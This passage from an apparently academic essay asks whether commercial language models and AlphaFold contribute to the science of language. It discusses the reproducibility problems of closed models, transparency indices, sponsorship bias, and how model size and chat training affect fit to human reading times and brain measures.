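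Treebanks are a stronger counterexample to the explanation-only view than Pasteur's work, because they give linguists evidence about syntax even though their makers had other aims. A contribution can even be accidental. Piantadosi compared research on language models to the early history of medicine, when people knew that lemons treated scurvy but not why. Kodner and colleagues replied that a treatment that works is not a theory of the disease. They are right, but the lemons' effect was still an excellent reason to suspect that scurvy was related to diet, even if the people who handed them out wanted only a healthy crew.

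This suggests a workable definition, in which something contributes to the science of language if it gives people a better reason than before to accept, reject or take seriously an answer to a question about language. Work can do this even if the people who produced it weren't aiming at understanding, because whether it adds to understanding depends on what other people can justifiably conclude from it.

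The definition excludes things that only keep research going. A grant pays a linguist's salary, but it is not a reason to believe anything about syntax. Trying to explain language is not enough to meet the definition either. Chesi complains that plainly incorrect generalisations pass from one peer-reviewed linguistics paper to the next, and the linguists who wrote those papers were presumably trying to explain language.

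The wording is "take seriously" because a system may suggest a good idea without establishing it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that neural networks nobody understands can still lead scientists to justified breakthroughs, and that philosophers can see how only by looking at the network's role in the wider process of discovery. If a network points to a pattern and researchers then confirm it by other means, their reasons for accepting the pattern need not depend on how the network works.

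### AlphaFold

A harder case is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts extremely well but may explain very little. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape matters greatly for what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and the public database of its predictions covers more than 200 million proteins, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

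AlphaFold relies heavily on evolutionary evidence. Related proteins in different species have slightly different sequences. If the amino acid at position 20 tends to change whenever the one at position 75 does, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, so that a change in one requires a matching change in the other. AlphaFold's network takes a protein's sequence and an alignment of related sequences and turns them into coordinates. It learned to do this from the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive of known structures that plays a similar role to a treebank. The developers' paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describes a design with some physics and geometry built in but few handcrafted rules. For instance, the network gets hydrogen bonds right without a rule for scoring them.

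Critics doubt that any of this explains folding. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) calls AlphaFold an oracle that gives no new understanding directly, though people might gain some from it later. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (2024) similarly holds that it cannot directly produce theoretical contributions to the science of folding. Experimental evidence also supports these philosophical arguments. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) compared the folding pathways generated by eight prediction methods, including AlphaFold 2, with experimental folding data. The methods captured some information about the pathways but did worse than a trivial classifier that used features such as the length of the chain.

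Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, tested the newer AlphaFold 3 by altering the sequences of 200 proteins with substitutions that should destroy the structure. With 40% of the amino acids changed, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, for single-chain proteins. Feldman and colleagues compared these predictions with AlphaFold's original ones, not with laboratory structures of the altered proteins, so the test mainly shows that AlphaFold is insensitive to the changes. But they also tested 15 proteins that experiments had shown to switch shape when particular regions mutate, and the predictions hardly changed for those either.

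In a follow-up, *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) removed the related sequences. The average similarity between the predicted and real structures fell from 0.94 to 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match. They suggest that AlphaFold 3 works rather like an advanced system for recognising known folds.

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, present evidence on the other side. They show that AlphaFold can rank candidate structures by quality, and argue from this that the earlier version learned an approximate energy function, which measures how physically stable a shape is, and needs the evolutionary data to find a stable shape among the enormous number of possible ones. The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, because a network could contain a rough measure of stability and still depend on related sequences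 for its search. But a good measure of stability should change when someone replaces two-fifths of a protein with unsuitable parts.

Whether AlphaFold contributes to biology therefore depends on the question. It often gives biologists a very good reason to accept an answer about a protein's shape, and experimenters use its predictions to interpret their own measurements. So far it has offered little on how the chain folds into that shape. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, a commentary on AlphaFold 2, dismisses as "semantics" the objection that solving the prediction problem should have brought understanding, but it also lists the folding path and the protein's later movements as outside AlphaFold 2's scope. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that such systems can provide real forms of understanding without explanations in the traditional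 sense.

AlphaFold is thus a strong counterexample to the explanation-only view, whichever side is right about what it learned. Biologists now have good evidence about millions of protein shapes and can use it to explain what proteins do. The Nobel Prize is not what makes AlphaFold a counterexample, since a prize is also a kind of social success.

Protein structure prediction is a less helpful precedent for language models than it looks. Biologists wanted to know the shapes of proteins, and measuring them is slow, so an accurate prediction is valuable in itself. Linguists already have billions of sentences and seldom care which word comes next. A model that predicted text perfectly would mostly give them more text. To contribute, it has to help in some other way, for instance by supplying surprisals (measures of how unexpected each word is) that predict how long people take to read each word.

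### The case for putting theory first

Chesi insists that "any relevant scientific progress is driven by theoretical insight" and not by searching through data with costly computational or experimental methods. Chesi thinks linguists need a few well-chosen contrasts, not a bigger corpus, to show that one theory is better than another. This is good advice, because sentences on which two theories agree don't help linguists choose between them, however many there are.

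But insight often needs material that other people collected. The insight that paired changes reveal contacts between amino acids made AlphaFold far more accurate, but it would not have yielded so many structures without the Protein Data Bank. Chesi does not want linguists to work alone either. He concludes that if their only purpose remains explaining language to one another, neighbouring fields will be right to be sceptical.

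Ramchand is more worried about what linguists will come to want. She uses "dataism" to mean treating patterns in data as the object of study and reproducing them as success. A generative linguist wants to understand the system in the mind that produces sentences, whereas a dataist would be content with a machine that produced similar ones. Ramchand calls dataism "the real existential threat" and predicts that it will lead to dead ends whenever a solution has to be extended to new cases. AlphaFold's trouble with altered proteins fits this prediction rather well. It does best on proteins like those found in nature and is much less reliable at predicting the effects of changes not found in nature.

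Ramchand's warning is a good reason for linguistics as a whole to keep explanation among its goals, but it doesn't justify rejecting every contribution from people with other goals, and Ramchand doesn't use it that way. Ramchand wants linguists to take neural networks away from those building artificial general intelligence and use them to test theories of the mind.

A sceptic could accept all this and still say language technology has contributed very little. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, comes close to this position. Someone who can build a clock understands how to measure time, and someone who can build a mechanical calculator understands arithmetic, but Popescu-Belis doubts that the same holds for chatbots and language. Early translation programs were supposed to analyse the forms of words, then sentence structure, then meaning,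 much as linguists divide up the subject. The simplified versions that engineers built did not help anyone understand how people translate. The n-gram models that took over in the 1990s resembled human speakers even less. Popescu-Belis observes that the better today's models imitate people, the less their creators seem to understand how they do it. He concludes that language technology "has not substantially deepened our understanding" of how human minds process language.

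This is probably fair as a judgement on what engineers learn by building chatbots. However, much of the evidence consists of differences between models and people, such as transformers' lack of specialised brain areas or varieties of synapse. A system that is nothing like a brain can still give people a reason to accept or reject a claim about language. Hao and others see the contribution in the experiments that use models to predict reading times or to test what a learner could pick up from text, which Popescu-Belis does not discuss. The word "substantially" also allows for small contributions, such as Pereira's correction of one step in Chomsky's argument about "Colorless green ideas".

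## Secrecy, replication and trust in what companies report

A linguist willing to learn from a commercial product still needs a way to check what it does. Kodner and colleagues complained in 2023 that nobody outside OpenAI knew GPT-4's architecture, its training data, how often the company updated it, or what hand-tuning and output filters it had. Such secrecy stops other researchers from repeating an experiment and leaves them relying on the company's word.

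### Repeating an experiment on a chat product

Suppose a linguist tests whether a chat product has learned English agreement. In March the linguist gives it 400 sentence beginnings to continue, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and it uses the right verb form in 90% of them. In June a colleague repeats the test with the same beginnings and gets 70%. Chance can't explain the drop of 20 percentage points, which is more than seven times its standard error of about 2.7 points.

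The colleague can't find out why the result changed. The company may have trained the model further, which would change its parameters. It may instead have kept the same model but changed the hidden instructions it puts before every user's message, the method for picking a word from the model's probabilities, or a filter on the output. The first linguist may also have made a mistake. Only a mistake would be a reason to doubt the March result, and nobody can run the March version again to look for one.

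A rise would be no easier to interpret. If the June score were 99%, the product might have become better at agreement, or the company might have trained it on its users' conversations, including the one that contained the 400 test items.

To repeat the experiment properly, the colleague needs the same parameters, so that both linguists test the same model. The colleague also needs to know what the training data contained, to check whether it included the test items, and how the model was later tuned, to separate what it learned by predicting text from what the company rewarded. Both linguists can easily get the same parameters by downloading the same base model. When they compute the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", they should get the same number, apart from differences due to hardware and software.

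Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that these problems all occur in real products. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had a March and a June version in 2023, and scores on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by as much as 60% between versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5.

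A chat product doesn't allow the standard test of grammar, which compares the model's probabilities for a minimal pair of sentences chosen by the researcher. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that provides such probabilities. A linguist can ask a chatbot which of two sentences is grammatical, but this tests the different skill of answering questions about grammar, and it seems to favour larger and more heavily tuned models.

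Closed models can also disappear within weeks. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that named fifteen models and took its measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen were no longer available. The researchers could redo their analyses only because they had saved the raw outputs.

Researchers can also hinder replication by sharing incomplete code and data. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI's models. They could run only five, of which two seemed partly reproducible and none fully. The other 13 would have failed even with open models, because the researchers had not shared enough of their code and data for others to reuse.

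### What companies disclose now

Companies have not become much more open since Kodner and colleagues wrote. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) give 13 AI companies a score out of 100 for how much they disclose, from training data to usage policies. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024, and fell to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A middle group that includes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta averaged 36.

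Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 in a year. It also cautions that the criteria changed in 2025, so some of the general decline may come from stricter scoring. But some companies did stop publishing some information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed in 2024 how much computation it had used for training, but did not in 2025.

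Training data is one of the subjects companies disclose least about. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports results on. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a model scored well because of its ability or because it had memorized the answers.

A company's overall score includes many criteria that a linguist can ignore, such as whether it pays people to report security flaws. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied only the 24 criteria that concern a base model's training to 41 releases. The 27 releases with public parameters but little else met 5.19 criteria on average, while the 14 that also came with substantial training code and data resources met 16.07. Some of this gap exists by definition, because Islam and Zaman used the availability of code and data both to sort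 the releases and to score them. Still, none of the 27 gave enough information for outsiders to replicate its training data.

Meta's models are a good example because Kodner and colleagues discussed one of them. The first Llama met ten of the criteria, Llama 2 met six and Llama 3.1 met eight. Meta's report on the first Llama listed the sources of its training text and the share from each, but the later reports contain no equivalent list. Islam and Zaman found that disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases from various developers, and rose in six.

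The European Open Source AI Index, which is based on work by Liesenfeld and Dingemanse at Radboud University, rates the openness of models on 14 criteria, including whether the training data, code and parameters are available. In its July 2025 ranking of text models, OLMo came first, Pythia was near the top, and Meta's Llama models were all in the lower half. The index team describes openness as a matter of degree and says that very little about Llama is open except its parameters.

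IBM's Granite was also slightly below the middle of that ranking, although IBM scored 95 for transparency. This is possible because a company can describe many of its practices carefully without releasing the materials. The description may be enough for a customer, but a linguist needs the training text itself to check whether a construction occurs in it.

### Values or technology

Dingemanse has also made a broader case against relying on closed models. Replying to Futrell and Mahowald's target article, Dingemanse and Cuskley (2026), in *For robust research, center values, not technology*, list five values from the Dutch code of conduct for research integrity:

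- honesty, which means reporting methods and sources accurately;
- scrupulousness, or care at every stage of the work;
- transparency;
- independence from commercial and political interests;
- responsibility, which includes avoiding harm to society and the environment.

They think language models make it possible, for the first time, to undermine all five at once. Developers keep training data secret. The products are so easy to use that researchers overlook how the answers are produced. Subscriptions tie researchers to one supplier, and training and running the models both use a lot of energy.

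Their best example is text-davinci-002, a model to which OpenAI gave researchers nominally free access. Thousands of papers from 2021 to 2023 relied on it, and OpenAI withdrew it in late 2023. One of these papers argued that language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics, and had to add that the replacement model was "less sophisticated at understanding complex tasks". OpenAI presumably had no opinion about the paper's conclusion, but its decision about which products to offer still determined whether anyone could check it. Researchers can therefore lose some independence to a company even when it has no interest in their results.

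Court evidence revealed that Meta had trained Llama on LibGen, a database of pirated books that includes thousands of works on linguistics. Dingemanse and Cuskley remark that a child's effortless command of Russian case would impress us much less if the child had studied virtually every description of it. A model trained on grammars of Russian may still have learned the language from ordinary sentences, but its success is no longer good evidence that ordinary sentences were enough.

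The charge is weaker when applied to honesty. Work that nobody can repeat is less transparent, but a linguist who reports which product they used, and on what date, has still been honest.

Dingemanse and Cuskley call language models fascinating artefacts that deserve careful study, but they object to putting any technology at the centre of linguistics. Other technologies have been presented as revolutionary before, and more will be, so methods that linguists build around language models may date quickly, while the standards for good research will not. They also worry that linguists who treat text models as essential will pay even more attention to writing and even less to conversation.

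In "Separate the Science From the Technology", a section of their response, Futrell and Mahowald accept that values should come first. They say they recommend research on models for its scientific value, and that universities and non-profits have already met the challenges Dingemanse and Cuskley describe. Their examples are Pythia, from EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. They add that the human brain is also a black box, whereas researchers know exactly what text these models were trained on and how their architecture works.

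The developers of Pythia and OLMo publish the models' parameters, training data, training code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). A linguist can search the data for a test sentence, or compare checkpoints to see when a model starts to get agreement right. The Allen Institute, which develops OLMo, also publishes material on later tuning. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, the OLMo 3 release included a new dataset for training after the base model stage and full details of how the institute trained its reasoning models. OLMo scored 89 on the company's openness index, the highest score at the index's launch.

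Futrell and Mahowald call these training pipelines "fully transparent", which is a slight exaggeration. OLMo 3 met 17 of Islam and Zaman's 24 criteria. The missing information included the name of the organisation that supplied the computing power, which hardly matters to a linguist, and an adequate breakdown of the training data by language. The breakdown does matter, but a linguist can make one because the data are public.

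Futrell and Mahowald have a good answer to the complaint about secrecy, as long as linguists use open models such as Pythia. Studying Pythia doesn't help anyone check a paper about text-davinci-002. Dingemanse and Cuskley had already granted that open models might help somewhat, but they pointed out that for the most widely used ones, only the parameters are public. On energy, Futrell and Mahowald reply that linguists can train their own small models with very little energy. This is true, but it doesn't reduce the energy that commercial models use.

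### When the strongest models are closed

Choosing an open model usually means choosing a weaker one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows that on 1 September 2026 the four models that scored highest on a general index of ability were closed, and the next four had public parameters. Mozilla estimates that open models lag by about four months. But it examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The models close behind the leaders are therefore open only in the sense that anyone can download them.

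How much this matters depends on what a linguist wants to show. The following table adapts a scheme by Michaelov and colleagues to questions about language, and assumes that the experiment is otherwise a good one:

| Claim | Closed chat product | Public parameters only | Public parameters, data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some machine can do a certain task | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| A given model prefers the grammatical sentence in minimal pairs | Not enough | Enough | Enough |
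| A given internal state makes the model choose "are" | Not enough | Often enough | Enough |
| A model learned a construction that was absent from its training text | Not enough | Not enough | Enough |

Much of the research on grammar doesn't need the strongest models. GPT-2, released in 2019, already chooses the right verb often enough for linguists to study how it does so. Researchers can run such experiments on Pythia or OLMo with little loss beyond the prestige of using a newer model.

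The loss is greater with abilities that only the strongest models have. Some critics had tested whether models could judge a string of invented words, "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts", after learning that "glart" could be a noun for a group of aliens or a verb for pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald tried this on the latest versions of ChatGPT and Claude and found the answers "linguistically excellent", though they do not generally endorse testing models with single prompts. One good answer refutes the claim that no model can do this, but it doesn't show how the model did it, how often it would succeed, or whether its training data included discussions of similar puzzles from linguistics books.

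If open models continue to lag behind closed ones by only a few months, linguists will soon be able to download a model with roughly the abilities of today's best closed models and examine its internal states. They still won't have its training data unless developers start releasing it. The access objection therefore remains strongest against claims about learning, which matter most to the dispute over innate knowledge because that dispute is about what a learner can get from a given body of experience.

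### What sponsorship does to results

Open data would let outsiders check many of a company's claims. Until companies release their data, outsiders have to decide how far to believe those claims. The best evidence on how a sponsor's interests affect research comes from medicine.

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They drew on 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. They concluded that studies paid for by the manufacturer have results and conclusions more favourable to the product than studies paid for by others.

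The conclusions of industry-sponsored studies also matched their own results less often than those of studies with other funding, with a risk ratio of 0.83. If the two matched in 90 out of 100 studies with other funding, for example, they would match in about 75 out of 100 with industry funding. This figure is less certain than the main finding, since it rests on six papers and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 0.98.

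A more recent study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials that industry funded alone and about 80% of trials that it funded jointly with others. The difference doesn't prove that funding biased the results, because companies may prefer to pay alone for trials of their most promising products.

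Lundh and colleagues found that standard checks for bias in a study's methods did not explain the effect of sponsorship. Peer review may therefore not be enough to make companies' reports on language models trustworthy, because a study can look sound to a careful reviewer and still belong to a body of work that favours the sponsor.

No one seems to have measured a sponsorship effect in language research. Bosten and Kleinberg take their evidence for one from medicine and nutrition. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* reports that AI papers with industry funding increasingly cite one another and cite fewer papers without industry funding. This is evidence about whose work gets attention, but not about whether the findings favour the sponsor.

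Medicine is easier to study in this respect because most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. Papers on language models vary much more in design. A reasonable start would be to compare the scores companies report for their models with those independent researchers get on the same tests.

The medical figures are also a poor guide to how large the effect would be. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to work. An AI company wants its model to look capable, so a linguist should be wary when the company announces that the model understands language. But the company has no obvious stake in whether GPT-2's agreement errors resemble those of human speakers. Bosten and Kleinberg note that a company may even protect itself by presenting a finding as more uncertain than it is.

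### A proof that anyone can check

Some claims require no trust in the company. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing has 100 points and 180 such pairs, and other arrangements have more. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

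OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in this result, and outsiders could not inspect the model. But a mathematician can check every step of the proof without knowing anything about the system that wrote it. For this reason, Michaelov and colleagues count mathematical proofs among the few good scientific uses of a closed model. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI only about how the model found the proof and how much help it had.

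A closed model could contribute to linguistics in the same way. Suppose a theory implies that no English speaker would accept a certain kind of sentence, and a chatbot produces a possible counterexample. A linguist can ask English speakers whether they accept the sentence, and their answers don't depend on the company's motives or secrets. If the company then claimed that its model had learned the underlying rule from ordinary text alone, linguists would need to see the text to check this.

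## Whether commercial training makes models less useful for studying people

Even if outsiders could check everything a company reported, the product objection would remain, because a program trained for other purposes may be quite unlike a human speaker. Researchers can test one version of this objection. Companies train models to predict text accurately, which makes their products more capable, and to follow instructions. If this training leads models away from human language, they should become less useful for studying people as they get better at both.

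### The data gap

By Kodner and colleagues' figures, a child hears at most 100 million tokens in ten years, and GPT-3's training text was 3,000 times as long. The gap has since grown. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, estimate that an English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Even this ratio understates the difference, because children do not need 12 years to learn the grammar. Kodner and colleagues note that children learning English produce agreement and many major constructions within three or four years, after about a third of that input.

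Futrell and Mahowald list Chomsky among the critics who think that models trained on so much data, with such a different architecture, are irrelevant to the study of people. The difference in data is certainly a serious problem for claims about how children learn. It is less obviously a problem for claims about how adults read, because two readers can expect the same words after very different amounts of practice. Researchers can measure whether models and adults expect the same words.

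### Fitting surprisal to reading times

People usually spend longer on a word the less predictable it is. To find out how well a model captures this, researchers record how long people spend on each word of a text, and compute the word's surprisal under the model. They then fit two equations to the data. In simplified form, the first is:

time = a + b × length + c × position in the sentence

The second equation adds a term for surprisal, d × surprisal. If d were 3 milliseconds per bit, a word with a surprisal of 8 bits would take 15 milliseconds longer to read than a word of the same length and position with a surprisal of 3 bits. The more the extra term improves the fit, the better the model's expectations match the readers'.

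Until about 2022, most studies found that models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...?*, found the opposite with newer and larger models. They tested 17 models from three families, with between about 125 million and 66 billion parameters. One set of reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories, pressing a button to see each new word. The other came from the eye movements of ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. In all three families, the fit to reading times got worse with every increase in model size.

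The larger models made errors mainly on nouns and adjectives, especially names, which were much more predictable to the models than to people. Oh and Linzen give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of ...". A large model will probably predict "Tupelo", but a reader who never knew or has forgotten where Presley was born will not.

In a follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), Oh and Schuler varied the size of the models and the amount of training text. Most models of a modern size predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens and got worse with more training. Oh and Schuler therefore attribute the poorer fit mainly to the amount of training data. Two billion tokens is less than 1% of what GPT-3 was trained on, but a child would need 200 years to hear that many.

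*Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2026) confirmed the decline. It combined four sets of reading times and found that, after the first two billion tokens of training, both further training and larger size made the fit worse. It used the Pythia models, which a non-profit trained, so the effect does not require a profit motive, although commercial success made training on this scale normal.

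### Why better predictors fit worse

Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch between models and human readers to memory. Models retain far more facts and turns of phrase than any reader, sometimes after seeing them only a handful of times. They also keep an exact record of the text in front of them, so they can predict a repeated passage almost perfectly, whereas people rereading a passage speed up less than they would if they remembered it word for word. In several studies, models fit human reading better when researchers gave them only the last few words or made them weight recent words more heavily. Oh and Linzen call their evidence preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts. They propose asking readers which facts they know, then checking whether those readers slow down at the facts they don't know.

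Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, suspect the explanation has more to do with how eyes move. A reader's first look at a word typically lasts less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs at least 110 of those to prepare the next eye movement, so the reader has to decide when to move on before fully working out how the preceding words fit together. If so, reading times should mostly depend on simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the one before it.

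Michaelov and Levy tested this with word counts from collections of up to trillions of tokens. The frequencies of single words and two-word sequences correlated best with reading times, and the correlation weakened as sequences got longer. They also followed three families of neural networks through training. The more closely a network's surprisals resembled those from two- and three-word counts, the better they tended to match reading times, and most correlations between these two measures were above 0.9.

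Those correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. In Pythia, for instance, both kinds of resemblance rise early in training and fall later, so anything else that peaked at around two billion tokens would also correlate with them. The results from simple counts are better evidence because they don't depend on how a network's training proceeds. If Michaelov and Levy are right, a large model's poor fit may mean that reading times reflect only the shallower part of what people do with language, and it would not show that the model had learned the language in an inhuman way.

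A third result suggests that large models still contain the more human expectations. A transformer computes its prediction in a series of steps called layers, and researchers usually convert only the last layer's output into probabilities. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) applied the same conversion to the earlier layers of 21 open models. An earlier layer typically predicted reading times better than the last one, and the inner layers of large models did as well as small models or better. In one set of self-paced reading times, surprisals from the first fifth of the layers improved the fit about 13 times as much as those from the last fifth, but the ratio was only about 1.6 for the eye movements of newspaper readers.

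This undermines the simple conclusion that large models are unlike readers. But researchers have more chances to find a good layer in a model with 64 layers than in one with six, which may explain some of the large models' success.

### Comparisons with the brain

Researchers also study reading with the N400, an electrical response that electrodes on the scalp pick up about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Unexpected words produce a larger one. Michaelov and Bergen used surprisals from Pythia to predict the N400 in nine earlier studies and found the opposite of the pattern for reading times. After the first two billion tokens, larger models and longer training gave a better fit.

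They suggest that reading times depend more on surface statistics and the N400 more on meaning. This fits their finding that models mostly learn simple next-word prediction during the first two billion tokens and get better at producing coherent text later. Jacobs and Grobol (2026) found similar evidence in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, which compared models' predictions with the words people supply when asked to complete a sentence. The larger models' predictions were closer in meaning to people's answers, although even the best models gave those answers too little probability.

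Brain scans are harder to interpret. Researchers usually give a model the same text that people hear or read in a scanner. They fit an equation that predicts brain activity from the list of numbers that represents each stretch of text inside the model, then test it on text they did not use for fitting.

Several studies reviewed in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that larger models predict brain activity better, and in one of them each doubling in size added about the same improvement. But larger models also represent each word with a longer list of numbers, which gives the equation that predicts brain activity more inputs. When one of the studies corrected for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. The N400 results avoid this problem because surprisal is a single number per word, regardless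 of the model's size.

Greater ability may also limit how useful models are for studying people. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) cites work in which larger models matched the brain more closely, but the match stopped improving once models reached roughly human competence in language. Perhaps training beyond that point mainly adds knowledge and skills that the brain's language areas don't supply.

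Researchers have still used large models to learn about people's brains, whatever purpose companies built them for. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls language models the best available models of the brain's language network, the areas that respond selectively to language. It describes an experiment in which researchers used one of OpenAI's GPT models to choose sentences that should strongly excite or suppress this network, and the sentences had those effects in new participants. The researchers then examined what the sentences had in common and found that surprisal and well-formedness mattered most.

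### What chat training changes

Turning a base model into an assistant may make it less useful for studying people. In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, in some cases with the help of human ratings. They used reading times from two collections and tried three measures of predictability, including surprisal.

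They report that instruction training often made the fit worse, though their figures taken alone are mixed. In their table's 34 comparisons between a tuned model and its base version, the fit fell in 19 and rose in 15. With surprisal alone, it rose in eight of 14. The results also varied by model family. GPT-3.5 always did worse than GPT-3, while one of the Falcon models improved on every measure.

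Kuribayashi and colleagues found stronger evidence by comparing each tuned model with base models that predict text about equally well. In 32 of the 34 cases, the tuned model fitted reading times worse than expected from the trend among base models. Instruction training makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and among base models, worse predictors fit reading times better, so this loss of accuracy should have improved the tuned models' fit.

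Model size still mattered much more than instruction tuning, so a linguist who wants to predict reading times has more to gain from choosing a small model than from avoiding a tuned one. In the data from the ten stories, surprisal improved the fit by 15.5 units with the smallest OPT model and by 7.8 with the largest. Instruction tuning never changed this improvement by more than about 1.2 units in either direction.

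Prompting did not solve the problem. Kuribayashi and colleagues asked the tuned models to complete text as a person would. They told the models, for example, that people are worse than language models at predicting words and make careless errors. Some prompts helped, particularly those that asked for simple grammar, but the tuned models still did worse than small base models. Asking a model directly how hard a word would be to read worked less well than measuring the model's probabilities.

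Chat training looks better when models are compared with brain scans. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) reports that it brought models closer to brain recordings but generally did not improve their match to reading times. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) confirmed the first result with 14 open models, whose match to brain activity improved substantially. The only direct comparison on the N400 is *EEGym*, a graduate course project at MIT by Hutchinson, Baek and Cy. It used data from 98 people and found that base models did better than tuned ones, but it is much weaker evidence.

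Chat training may even be necessary for a model to say whether a sentence is grammatical, which base models seem unable to do when asked explicitly. According to Lupyan's *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), this ability appears after training on a small set of instructions and answers, even if none of them concern grammar. Many adults can judge a sentence to be grammatical but meaningless, so the tuned model is more like them in this respect. But Lupyan points out that young children use language very well without being able to make such judgements.

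### Models built for research

Linguists can also train models to suit their own questions. The BabyLM Challenge limits entrants to 100 million words, and about 40% of the data it supplies is transcribed speech to children or text written for children. Writing in 2023, before the first round, Kodner and colleagues doubted that small models would improve much. Oh and Linzen now conclude from the challenge that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text.

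This answers part of the objection about data, but 100 million words is roughly what a ten-year-old has heard. A model that needed all of them to learn agreement would still have needed about three times as many words as a child. A smaller training set also doesn't remove the shortcuts that Kodner and colleagues suspect in grammar tests such as BLiMP.

Nobody yet knows whether models of this kind are also better guides to how adults read. Oh and Linzen say it is an open question whether training on the BabyLM data would fix the problem of superhuman memory. Models fit reading times best after training on about two billion tokens, 20 times the BabyLM limit, so the best amount of text for studying reading may be quite different from the amount a child hears. Oh and Linzen therefore suggest other changes too, for example making models forget, or giving them some credit for expecting a word with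 roughly the right meaning, such as another city instead of Tupelo.

Building linguistic knowledge into a network doesn't guarantee success either. Chesi's 2024 entry, built around Merge, barely reached the baseline on BLiMP. Chesi found that the model's choices were consistent, and its score doesn't rule that out, because a model that gets 90% of the pairs right for half of the grammatical phenomena and 10% for the other half averages 50%, the same as one that guesses. Still, a model isn't a better guide to people than a commercial one just because a linguist designed it for a linguistic purpose.

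Small models have a great advantage because researchers can afford to train many of them and change one thing at a time. Training each one takes an estimated 36 cents' worth of electricity, which Futrell and Mahowald compare to baking a cake or doing the laundry. They were answering critics who had brought up the nuclear reactors that Google ordered for its data centres. The estimate leaves out the cost of the computer and the researcher's time, but it shows that linguists don't need a company's budget for this kind of work.

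### All models, the largest models or chat products?

The product objection could apply to every language model, only to the largest, or only to chat products. The best evidence for the broadest version comes from sentences that mislead the reader, such as "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion". Most readers first assume that the hiker found the dog, and have to think again when they reach "was". Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading sentences like this, and compared them with 409 sets of surprisals from language models. The table shows how much extra difficulty the misleading sentences caused, on average, compared with similar sentences that were clear from the start:

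| Extra difficulty | People, at the revealing word | Largest model prediction | People, at the next word | Largest model prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word before moving forward | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
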